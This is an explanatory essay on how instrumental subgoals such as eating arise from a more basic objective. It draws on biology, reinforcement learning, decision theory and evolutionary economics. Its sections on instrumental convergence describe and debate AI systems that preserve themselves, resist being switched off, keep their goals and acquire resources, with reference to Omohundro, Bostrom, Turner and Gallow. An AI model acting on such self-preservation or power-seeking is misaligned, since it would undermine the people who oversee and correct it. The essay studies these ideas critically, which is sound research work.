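# Instrumental goals: how subgoals such as eating arise from a more basic objective

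## Ends, means and the objective behind them

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it expects this to bring about something else it wants. A terminal goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. The older terms are means and ends, and writers also use subgoals and fundamental goals. Saving money to buy a house is clearly a means, but eating is a less clear case. The standard biological explanation of hunger is that animals that looked for food left more descendants than animals that did not. This makes eating look like a means to reproduction, but the eater may not have that goal. For example, a woman who knows she will never have children still gets hungry.

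The puzzle arises because "eating is instrumental to reproduction" can mean two things. It can be a claim about how the eater reasons, that she wants children, believes she must eat to have them, and so eats. It can also be a claim about her ancestry, that natural selection favoured creatures that ate and she inherited their appetite. If a woman eats lunch only because she is hungry, only the claim about ancestry is true. Both claims are true of a woman who has the same inherited hunger but also eats because her doctor has advised her to put on weight before she tries for a baby.

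It is often impossible to tell from someone's behavior whether they want something for itself or as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her to learn her tastes. She may like vegetables better, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but she needs more vegetable dishes if she enjoys them and a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

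The two kinds of goal also differ in how long they last. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it. On this view, an instrumental goal in a well-functioning mind lasts only as long as it is useful. The condition about a well-functioning mind matters because people do keep up some routines that no longer serve their purpose.

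### Why the warbler left

Biologists separate the two meanings in their own way. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Ernst Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and considered all of them legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. Its body reacts to the shortening days and was ready to migrate once daylight had dropped below a certain number of hours. Finally, a mass of cold air arrived that day with a north wind.

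The day length and the cold air are proximate causes, which act on the bird now. The winter famine and the genetic constitution are ultimate causes, which explain why there are birds that react to day length at all. None of these causes requires the warbler to know about winter, and a bird that hatched in June has never seen one.

Mayr thought that biologists had had many pointless, heated arguments because they set one kind of cause against the other. He cited an old dispute about why tadpoles grow legs. Earlier writers had explained the growth as an adaptation to life on land. Then an experimenter fed thyroid gland to very young tadpoles, which cannot live on land, and they grew legs. The experiment identified a trigger for leg growth, which is compatible with legs being an adaptation to life on land. Two years after Mayr's paper, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions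 that students of animal behaviour still use: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops within one life (including through learning), what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved from earlier forms.

The proximate causes of the woman eating lunch include her emptying stomach, the smell of bread and the time of day. The ultimate cause is that her ancestors' appetites kept them alive long enough to have children. She need not be eating out of any wish to have children herself.

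### Fitness, and what "objective" means when nobody has one

Fitness is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes, including through relatives who carry copies of them. Luck does not count toward this expectation, so a warbler killed by lightning in its first summer may have been as fit as its siblings. Relatives matter because some animals, such as worker bees, pass on their genes mostly through the queen's offspring.

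Biologists often write as if fitness were something the organism is trying to get. The philosopher Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the practice: the organism's overall goal is to survive and reproduce, and finding food, attracting mates and raising young are intermediate goals on the way. Read literally, this would make every meal a piece of means-end reasoning. Okasha warns against reading it so. When a biologist explains that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead, the wanting stands for the evolutionary function of the behaviour. The bee itself, he thinks, really wants nothing and is following its hormones. (There is a further dispute about whether fitness can be a goal in any literal sense.)

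A more neutral term is "base objective", which means what an outside process selects or trains for. In evolution the base objective is fitness, and in machine learning it is the training reward. The resulting agent may not want the base objective, or even know that it exists.

In evolution, "objective" is shorthand. Engineers choose a training reward and can say what they meant by it, but nobody chose fitness. Some variants left more copies than others over many generations, and talk of an objective is a compact way to describe that record. Mayr insisted that an individual's behaviour is purposive, while natural selection "is definitely not". He based this contrast on the idea that each animal carries a program in its DNA. Okasha disagrees with that idea, because gene activity depends so heavily on the surroundings that a genetic "program" is at best a metaphor. The contrast doesn't depend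 on a genetic program, because some animals plausibly have inner states that represent where they are going and steer them there, while natural selection has no inner states.

Even very simple animals can track something other than what selection rewarded. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they respond to light, but selection probably favoured the behaviour for some other benefit. Wright thought the benefit was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like escape from predators. Light is a proxy, meaning a quantity pursued or rewarded in place of the one that matters because the two usually go together. The lamp breaks that link by changing the light alone.

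### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, can distinguish exactly between what is rewarded and what leads to reward. For example, a robot starts on the middle square of a corridor five squares long. A key lies on the leftmost square, and a prize is behind a locked door at the right-hand end. The robot moves one square at a time and picks up the key by stepping on it. It gets 10 points for reaching the prize, which ends the trial, and no points anywhere else. On every move, there is a one in ten chance that its battery dies and the trial ends early.

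The reward is the signal the robot gets for its present state or action. It is 10 at the prize and 0 everywhere else, including at the key. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards. The prize is five moves from the key square, and the robot survives each move with probability 0.9. It therefore reaches the prize with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the value of the key square is about 5.9.

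| State of the robot | Moves to the prize | Reward now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle square, no key | 7 | 0 | 4.8 |
| At the door, no key | 9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| On the key square, key in hand | 5 | 0 | 5.9 |
| At the door, key in hand | 1 | 0 | 9.0 |
| At the prize | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In two of the rows, the robot stands at the door and earns no reward, but the state is worth 9.0 with the key and 3.9 without it. The key accounts for the whole difference, even though it carries no reward of its own.

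These figures assume that the robot takes the shortest route. The rule it follows is its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The values depend on this policy. A robot that always moves right never picks up the key, so its starting square is worth zero. The corridor is also a simple case because its trials end. If an agent runs forever, its total reward can grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues subtract r*, the average reward per step under the best policy, from the reward r at each step. The value of a state is then the expected sum of (r − r*) from that state on, with a technical limit to make the sum well behaved.

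Their paper chooses to model what a human wants for its own sake as reward, so a terminal goal has reward, while a purely instrumental goal has value but no reward. A training reward, by contrast, is only the signal an agent learns from, and the agent may end up wanting the reward, the prize, the key or something else.

Suppose the robot learns slowly, so an engineer adds a point for picking up the key. This point is a proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers commonly add such rewards because frequent rewards for the means speed up learning. A proxy reward can also arise unintentionally when a system infers a reward function from people's choices. A person may prefer the robot at the door with the key to the robot at the door without it because of what the key leads to. A method that treats every preference as a measure of immediate reward will assign reward to the key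 itself. Alice's assistant can make the same mistake by treating vegetables as good in themselves.

### The devaluation test

To find out whether vegetables are a means or an end for Alice, we could convince her that they do nothing for her health and see what she orders. If she switches to ice cream, the vegetables were a means. In general, the devaluation test consists of removing the link between a means and its end, letting the agent learn of the change, and seeing whether the agent still pursues the means.

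Psychologists use two laboratory procedures with this logic, and they call only the second "devaluation". *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the first, contingency degradation, in which an animal that has learned to press a lever for food starts to get the food whether it presses or not. The food keeps its value, but pressing no longer makes a difference. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter keeps the link between pressing and food but makes the food less valuable to the animal. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, which goes back to Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then lets them eat pellets until they are full, or pairs the pellets with a drug that makes them sick. The rats then return to the chamber,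 where they can press the lever but get no pellets.

If pellets did come, the rat could learn that pressing now leads to something nasty, and a fall in pressing would show only that. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it already has: knowledge that the lever produces pellets, and a present judgement that pellets are not worth having. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the psychology of such behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion for goal-directed action.

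The test is better at confirming a means than an end. An agent that stops when the link breaks was almost certainly pursuing the means for the sake of the end. An agent that carries on might want the thing for itself or for some other purpose that the experimenter left intact. It might also be acting from habit, with a familiar cue triggering the behaviour without any goal, which is how psychologists usually interpret a rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that sensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation can confirm goal-directed control, but that the field has no established equivalent test that positively identifies a habit. Removing the usual route is a sensible extra check, because an agent that wants the thing should look for another way to get it, while a habit should stop when its cue is gone.

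People may also persist because the experimenter failed to devalue the outcome. Several research groups had people eat a snack until they were full, found that many kept pressing a key to earn more of it, and interpreted this as habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) doubt this interpretation because participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, and some may have wanted the snack for later. When the researchers used money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, habit-like responses became much rarer.

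The woman who will never have children has, in effect, taken this test. She knows that her eating can no longer lead to reproduction, and she still eats, so she does not eat in order to reproduce. She may eat for the taste, to stop feeling hungry, to stay alive or because it is noon, and each of these possibilities would need its own test. Researchers cannot run even the first test on most animals, because they cannot tell an animal that it is sterile. They have to test nearer links, such as the one between pressing a lever and getting food.

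### Where subgoals come from

There are three main accounts of how a subgoal arises from a more basic objective. On the planning account, an agent wants something, works out what would lead to it, and pursues that for as long as it helps. On the selection account, the subgoal comes from natural selection rather than the agent's own reasoning. Satisfying hunger is a built-in terminal goal for animals, which they have because pursuing it used to serve fitness. On the learning account, an agent first seeks a thing for what it leads to, and within its lifetime repetition or reward makes it seek that thing regardless of what follows.

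All three can be true of different goals, or of one goal in different animals, so the disagreement is mostly about how much each explains. They differ on four questions. What is an animal's goal when it eats? When does pursuing a means defeat the end? Has the behaviour of humans and other animals diverged from reproductive fitness, meaning that it follows their own goals and no longer serves that base objective? And do AI systems trained on a reward repeat the pattern?

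## Subgoals that an agent works out by planning

On the planning account, a subgoal is a step in a plan, and the agent cares about it only as far as the plan needs it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a shopper who plans to drive to the supermarket for chocolate and pockets the keys to unlock the car. The shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate. Driving there would no longer get the shopper any chocolate, so the shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

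The agent reasons backwards from an outcome it wants, asking what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until it reaches something it can do now. To choose between actions, it compares their expected utilities. It multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. In Yudkowsky's example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, these are also the expected utilities, so her sibling gives her the penicillin. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the same wish to save her would be a reason to withhold it.

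This calculation contains only actions, outcomes and probabilities, so it has no instrumental goals, and no number in it represents a desire for penicillin. Agents use subgoals because the full calculation is usually too long to carry out. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion possible versions. If the agent can find a halfway state that reliably leads to the end, it can search separately for a five-step route to that state and a five-step route onwards, which makes 200,000 versions in total.

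This shortcut fails when the halfway state doesn't lead to the final goal as it usually does. Being inside the car normally gets the shopper to the supermarket, but not if the shopper got in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. A good planner notices such cases and goes back to calculating from the final goal.

Instrumental values also can't be added together. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that adding them may count the same good more than once. The keys, the open door and the drive may each seem worth a bar of chocolate, but together they get the shopper only one.

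### A forager that wants only offspring

Yudkowsky also argues that an agent wanting only to pass on its genes would not need a separate terminal goal of eating to avoid starving, though people thinking about evolution sometimes assume it would. In the same way, people open car doors to get into their cars without having a terminal goal of opening car doors.

An invented example shows how such an agent would eat. Suppose an animal wants offspring and nothing else. It spends a fraction f of its day foraging and the rest breeding. It survives with probability min(1, 4f), which means that its chances rise steadily with foraging until a quarter of the day makes survival certain. If it survives, it has 1 − f offspring, on a scale where 1 is the yield of a whole day's breeding. Its expected offspring are therefore:

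min(1, 4f) × (1 − f)

Below a quarter of the day, this equals 4f(1 − f), which rises with f. Foraging for a tenth of the day gives 0.36, and a fifth gives 0.64. Above a quarter, survival is already certain, so the expression is 1 − f, which falls with f. The best choice is therefore a quarter of the day, which gives 0.75, so the animal eats every day even though it has no appetite.

If food becomes twice as rich, the chance of survival is min(1, 8f), and the animal cuts its foraging to an eighth of the day as soon as it learns of the change. The table also includes two cases with scarcer food.

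| Chance of survival | Best share of the day to forage | Resulting chance of survival | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 8f) | 1/8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| min(1, 4f) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| min(1, 2f) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(1, f) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the animal could guarantee its survival by foraging all day, but then it would have no time to breed. It does better by accepting a 50% chance of death, because survival is also only a means to breeding.

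If the animal learns that it is sterile, its expected offspring are zero whatever it does, so it has no reason to eat or to avoid eating. If it instead wants fitness that includes relatives' offspring, and can use its free time to help rear a sister's young, it has a reason to eat again. Even if its help is worth only a hundredth of what its own breeding would have been, the best choice is still to forage for a quarter of the day, because multiplying the whole expression by a constant doesn't move its peak. So this animal would forage normally with any prospect of passing on its genes, and lose all interest in food only when the prospect reached zero.

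People don't eat like this, as the woman who will never have children shows. An animal that planned only for fitness would also do badly in practice, mostly because it could know so little. But the example of the planner shows that an agent can eat regularly and sensibly without having eating as a terminal goal. The planner also has an advantage over an animal with fixed routines, because it can change its whole day in response to a single new fact about food.

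### Why different ends call for the same means

The calculation doesn't depend on the animal using its free time to breed. An animal that wanted only to sing or only to build nests would also forage for a quarter of its day. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals lead to the same subgoals.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012, listing five convergent means: staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies illustrates the claim with three deliberately silly goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping one's own reward button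 pressed. Factories would help with all three, since they can make computers, diamonds or walls to put around the button.

On this view, an agent can have a reason to preserve itself without fearing death. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being crushed by a truck, because otherwise the coffee won't arrive. If sacrificing itself were the best way to deliver the coffee, it might do so more readily than a human would, much as the forager risks its life when food is scarce.

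Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent acts in the same kind of world as the corridor robot, with a finite number of states and a reward attached to each. Suppose that one door leads to a single final state, such as being switched off, and another lets the agent choose among three final states. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, three-quarters put the highest reward behind the second door. An agent patient enough to care almost entirely about where it ends up will therefore take the second door in three-quarters of cases.

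Turner and colleagues extend this counting argument with general theorems. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the average value an agent could get from it across many possible reward functions. They prove that for most reward functions, meaning most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, the best policy keeps more options open. The proof requires a symmetry in the environment, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller set.

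These theorems apply to agents that already follow the best policy for their reward and can see exactly what state they are in, though Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to some agents that choose imperfectly. Counting shuffles also doesn't show which rewards an engineer would choose, or whether a trained agent would come to want its reward.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

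In his statement of the thesis, Bostrom says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), treat the usefulness of these things and the likelihood that agents will pursue them as two claims that need separate support. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, free food would be useful to the forager, but it will not spend more than a quarter of its day looking for food.

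Gallow then tests the second claim using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and models our ignorance by drawing the desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much the agent wants it. The expected score is the same for every world, a score is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and each world's score is independent of the others. He proves that for any two actions, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. For example, if its only options are to seize resources or leave them alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

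With three or more options, or with a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with many possible outcomes averages many random scores, so it tends to fall in the middle of the range, while an action with one sure outcome is more often the best or the worst available. The effect can be modest. In one of his illustrations, the three options have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

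The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between outcomes a and b, or change them so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping them is better if either of the outcomes it could then choose scores higher than the one it would get after the change. If the three scores are independent draws from the same distribution, this happens two-thirds of the time.

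Finally, the agent prefers actions that lead to more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards staying alive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

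He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would be catastrophic by default. An action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random, with each possible future scored independently. On that assumption, a future in which the agent starves in its first week is as likely as any other to be the one it wants most. Few engineers would aim for such desires, and natural selection is unlikely to produce them. An agent that wants offspring prefers more to fewer, so food and time help it in a predictable way. The same is true of an agent that wants diamonds or digits of pi. Someone who believes in convergence can therefore accept Gallow's proofs and deny that they apply to the agents we should expect.

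I find this reply strong, but it gives up the thesis's original aim of predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants. How far convergence holds now depends on which goals agents have. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes a similar view and adds that convergence depends on how rational the agents are. Gallow himself allows that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, and calls for empirical work on the desires of future AI systems.

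Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow thinks most plausible. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. Gallow reaches the opposite conclusion because his agent judges the change in advance, by the desires it has then. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, such as making its achievement more probable. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point that wanting some power is very different from wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, since states that seek power don't usually try to destroy all their competitors.

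### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

Convergence is worrying because agents with different ends may fight over the same means. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise.

In one example, a baker wants to make a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. The baker won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go and buy some. If the oven melts or the eggs get smashed during this errand, the baker will mind a great deal, because the cake still needs them. The goal of getting cocoa therefore has unstated constraints, since the baker must get it without making the other steps much harder.

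In the second example, the baker is a chef whose only terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. A customer orders the cake, so baking it is now a means to that goal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so he puts leftover eggs back where the others will look for them. Nearly every job in the kitchen needs clean plates and counter space, so he leaves them free and wipes down a counter when it is convenient. A baker whose terminal goal was the cake might instead take as much of both as possible.

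Wentworth and Lorell think that this resembles corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. They then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal, or could have only instrumental goals and avoid interfering with the means that most other agents need. They offer this as a research idea and suggest ways to formalise the constraints and to train systems to work alongside many copies of themselves.

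The point about the cocoa errand seems right and follows from the planning account, since a plan gives the agent a reason not to wreck its own later steps. The argument is weaker when it moves on to agents with other ends. Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. Any two agents who know they share an end will want to coordinate. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an agent with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots.

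Wentworth answered that it would build these things only in ways that left them available for other agents' plans. Harms accepted that he had misread the proposal, but he still doubted that such constraints would work, because the agent could hardly act under strict ones and could find a way around loose ones. He thinks a corrigible agent avoids this problem because it can ask a person.

Other readers challenged the kitchen example. One pointed out that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches, which have needs that no chef shares. Another argued that the friendliness disappears in law enforcement and war, where an opponent will try to drain any resources it can reach.

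The hardest question is what an agent with no terminal goal would be trying to do. On the planning account, a means gets all its value from the outcomes it leads to. If the agent doesn't care about any outcome, every action has an expected utility of zero, as it does for the sterile forager. One reader imagined goals arranged in a circle, so that the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A, but this gives neither goal any value. The proposal therefore needs some terminal goal, and it seems to rely on "keep the world usable for other agents". That may be a good goal to give an AI system, but somebody has to build it in and decide which agents count.

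### Necessary for an end

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) asks what kind of thing an instrumental goal is. Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature, such as an oak, from artefacts, such as a bed. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. When he says a system is "pursuing" something, he is describing how it functions.

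Fourie explains instrumental goals mainly by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which means that something must be so if a certain end is to be achieved. Building a house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, if a training objective rewards long-range planning and the system runs where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer asked for it. Other cases arise by accident, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and gets it back. Fourie thinks that training data, users' requests and infrastructure can also combine by accident to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal.

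He concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as features of the system rather than try to eliminate them like software bugs. They should choose the system's ends, constraints and surroundings so that whatever it needs to do is acceptable. For example, they could make hoarding resources less useful by shortening the period over which the system plans.

The advice is sensible, but "necessary" is too strong for much of what worries people. Building a house requires materials, but many goals don't require extra resources. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stockpiling anything would delay it. When a means is useful but not necessary, developers may be able to remove the agent's reason for pursuing it, as Fourie's own suggestion about planning periods implies.

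Something can also be hypothetically necessary without anyone working out that it is. Aristotle applied hypothetical necessity to living things as well as crafts, and an animal must eat to leave offspring whether or not it plans.

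## Subgoals that selection builds in as ends

Few animals could do the forager's calculation. On the selection account they don't need to, because they inherit likings that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Such a liking is a built-in terminal goal, or built-in end.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides expressed this view by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. The human taste for sugar is an example. Sugar triggers receptors on the tongue, which makes the eater want more. When calories were scarce, people with this taste ate more ripe fruit and left more descendants. But the receptors also respond in the same way to sweets that harm the eater. Similarly, a toaster is designed to make toast, but it won't widen its slots to fit a whole loaf.

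Some people object that the slogan confuses why an animal behaves as it does with how it does so. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, but it would be odd to deny that this was how it tried to win. On this view, animals maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. If they do badly in a strange environment, their expectations were wrong, which can happen to any maximiser.

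The usual reply is that Deep Blue's program scored chess positions and chose moves by working out which would lead to better scores, so it contained something very close to the aim of winning. An animal's brain may contain an estimate of how much food is left in a bush, but apparently nothing that represents how many descendants the animal has. People can think about descendants, and some knowingly decide to have none. They could be described as maximising expected fitness based on mistaken expectations, but a theory that can accommodate this behaviour rules out very little.

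The objection is right that both levels of explanation are legitimate, as Mayr said of the warbler. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when an animal learns that eating no longer serves reproduction. A fitness-maximiser would stop eating, like the sterile forager, while an adaptation-executer would keep eating.

It is harder to explain why selection produced animals that pursue food and sex rather than fitness itself. If animals that pursued fitness directly would leave more descendants, they should have replaced the others long ago. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to explain why they didn't.

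### Why hunger and not a wish for descendants?

Selection builds in some subgoals as ends partly because an animal and its ancestry supply different information. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare natural selection to the owner of a firm who can't watch the manager's daily work and so designs a contract that makes the manager want the right things. An animal can see where the berries are this week, which its genes could not have anticipated. It can't learn within one lifetime how much a varied diet adds to the number of its surviving young, but its inherited preferences can reflect this because selection has acted on many generations of its ancestors. In Robson and Robalino's model, it is best for the animal to inherit a utility function that values each mix of foods by its contribution to surviving young, and to work out for itself where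 to forage and for how long.

An animal that valued only offspring and tried to learn from experience which foods produce them would have too few births in one lifetime to learn from. Suppose option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. Each animal tries both options once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and picks at random if they tie. A does better in the trial with probability 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and half of those animals then pick A. So two-thirds of the animals commit to A and one-third to B, the worse option.

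An animal born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Leaving aside the trial itself, it has 5/3 offspring on average, while the experimenter has 14/9. This difference of about 7 percent compounds, so if the two types started out equally common, animals with the inborn liking would outnumber experimenters by about two to one after ten generations.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had earlier studied bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. He found that individuals whose utility function reflects the rate at which outcomes produce expected offspring can adapt quickly to any odds, using only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios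 leave out relevant ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorists. The arithmetic of small samples is hard to dispute, but it shows only that an inborn liking would have been an advantage, and animals could have come by their tastes some other way.

### A liking that makes up for ignorance

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagine an animal that cares about reproducing, and ask whether it would gain from liking food as well. When the animal finds food, it survives to breed with probability p if it eats and probability q if it doesn't. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the animal has only rough signals of them, such as a rival nearby or a spell of drought. It values surviving to breed at 1 and failing at 0, and it values eating at a further amount y, whatever happens afterwards.

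Let δ be the animal's estimate of p − q. It eats whenever

δ + y > 0

To maximise its fitness, it should eat whenever the true difference, Δ = p − q, is positive. If y is zero, the animal eats purely as a means, like the planner that wants only offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

In words, the animal should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating makes no difference, on average, to its chances. It follows that y = 0 is best only if the animal is right, on average, when it estimates that the two options are equally good. (The proof assumes that the true difference does not tend to fall as the animal's estimate rises.)

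In one of their examples, the animal sees p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its chance of breeding if it goes without food, q, is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this. Its signal about q is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it tends to overrate going without. When it thinks the options are equal, eating is better by 1/6 on average. More generally, E[Δ | δ = t] = 1/6 + t/2. This is zero when t = −1/3, so the best built-in liking for food is y = 1/3.

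The table gives the resulting chance of breeding, and adds a second animal that knows the true value of q.

| What the animal knows about going without food | No liking for food (y = 0) | Liking for food (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because its signal is noise | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| That it leaves a 1/3 chance of breeding | 0.556 | 0.500 |

The liking for food makes up for a little under half of what the first animal loses through ignorance. The second animal does best without the liking, which makes it eat on every occasion, however dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels make the general point that an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants, while one with imperfect knowledge gains from also valuing eating and sex.

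Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much easier for selection to change what an animal likes than to improve what it knows. Small mutations can make some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection will favour the strength of liking that works best, however complicated the reasons. Being born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more complicated changes to the brain. An animal can't learn such things quickly enough either, since a famine may come next year even after many generations of plenty.

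This difficulty arises in the model because the animal must use a single rule to turn every signal into an estimate, so it can't trust some kinds of evidence more than others. If selection could fit a separate rule to each kind of signal, the best y would be zero. Assuming a single rule is crude, but any real brain must use fewer rules than there are situations.

How strongly an animal is built to like something depends directly on how far it misjudges the thing's value, and only indirectly on the value itself. People who like sex and understand that courtship leads to it don't need an inborn love of courtship. When an animal's own judgement is almost worthless, the best built-in urge can be so strong that the animal has almost no choice. For example, people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because we rarely have reliable information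 that not blinking would be a good idea.

They also use the idea to explain why many people fear snakes while few fear mushrooms. Suppose that each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a one in a thousand risk of a fatal bite, and that a walker who isn't bitten notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is deadlier each time, but people who survive it stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and has a 63 percent chance of dying within a thousand trips. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms.

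How strongly an animal pursues a built-in end may also depend on what is in front of it. Many people can resist cashews in the pantry but not on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because our ancestors could judge some choices more reliably than others. A hunter could learn about herds and terrain, so when he thought a hunt was too dangerous, he was often right. He was less reliable when he thought he could safely pass up a steak, because he couldn't foresee a famine. A fixed liking for steak would either send him on too many bad hunts or let him refuse too many meals. He would do better with a moderate liking for steak and a dislike of leaving one uneaten when it is within reach.

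### How strong should the liking be?

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, derive a formula for the strength of a built-in end. Suppose an animal chooses how much fat, x, to put on before winter. Its fitness, F, falls with the square of the distance between x and the amount that turns out to be best. Ancestral experience points to an amount s, and the animal's own observations point to an amount t. Both are right on average but contain random error. The best choice is an average of s and t, weighted by how precise each of them is. (Precision here is one divided by the variance of the error.)

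The animal observes t but has no knowledge of s. It will nevertheless make the best choice if it maximises its expectation of

F − w(x − s)²

where w is the precision of the ancestral information divided by the precision of its own. The second term works like a discomfort that grows as the animal gets further from the weight that suited its ancestors. It does not need to know why it feels this.

Suppose s is 10 kg and t is 4 kg. If the two are equally precise, w is 1 and the animal puts on 7 kg. If its own information is nine times as precise, w is 1/9 and it puts on 4.6 kg. As its own information becomes even more precise, w approaches zero and the animal in effect wants only offspring.

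Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker has to cross so many. An inherited fear of large carnivores can safely override the hiker's own judgement, because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on conditions they can see.

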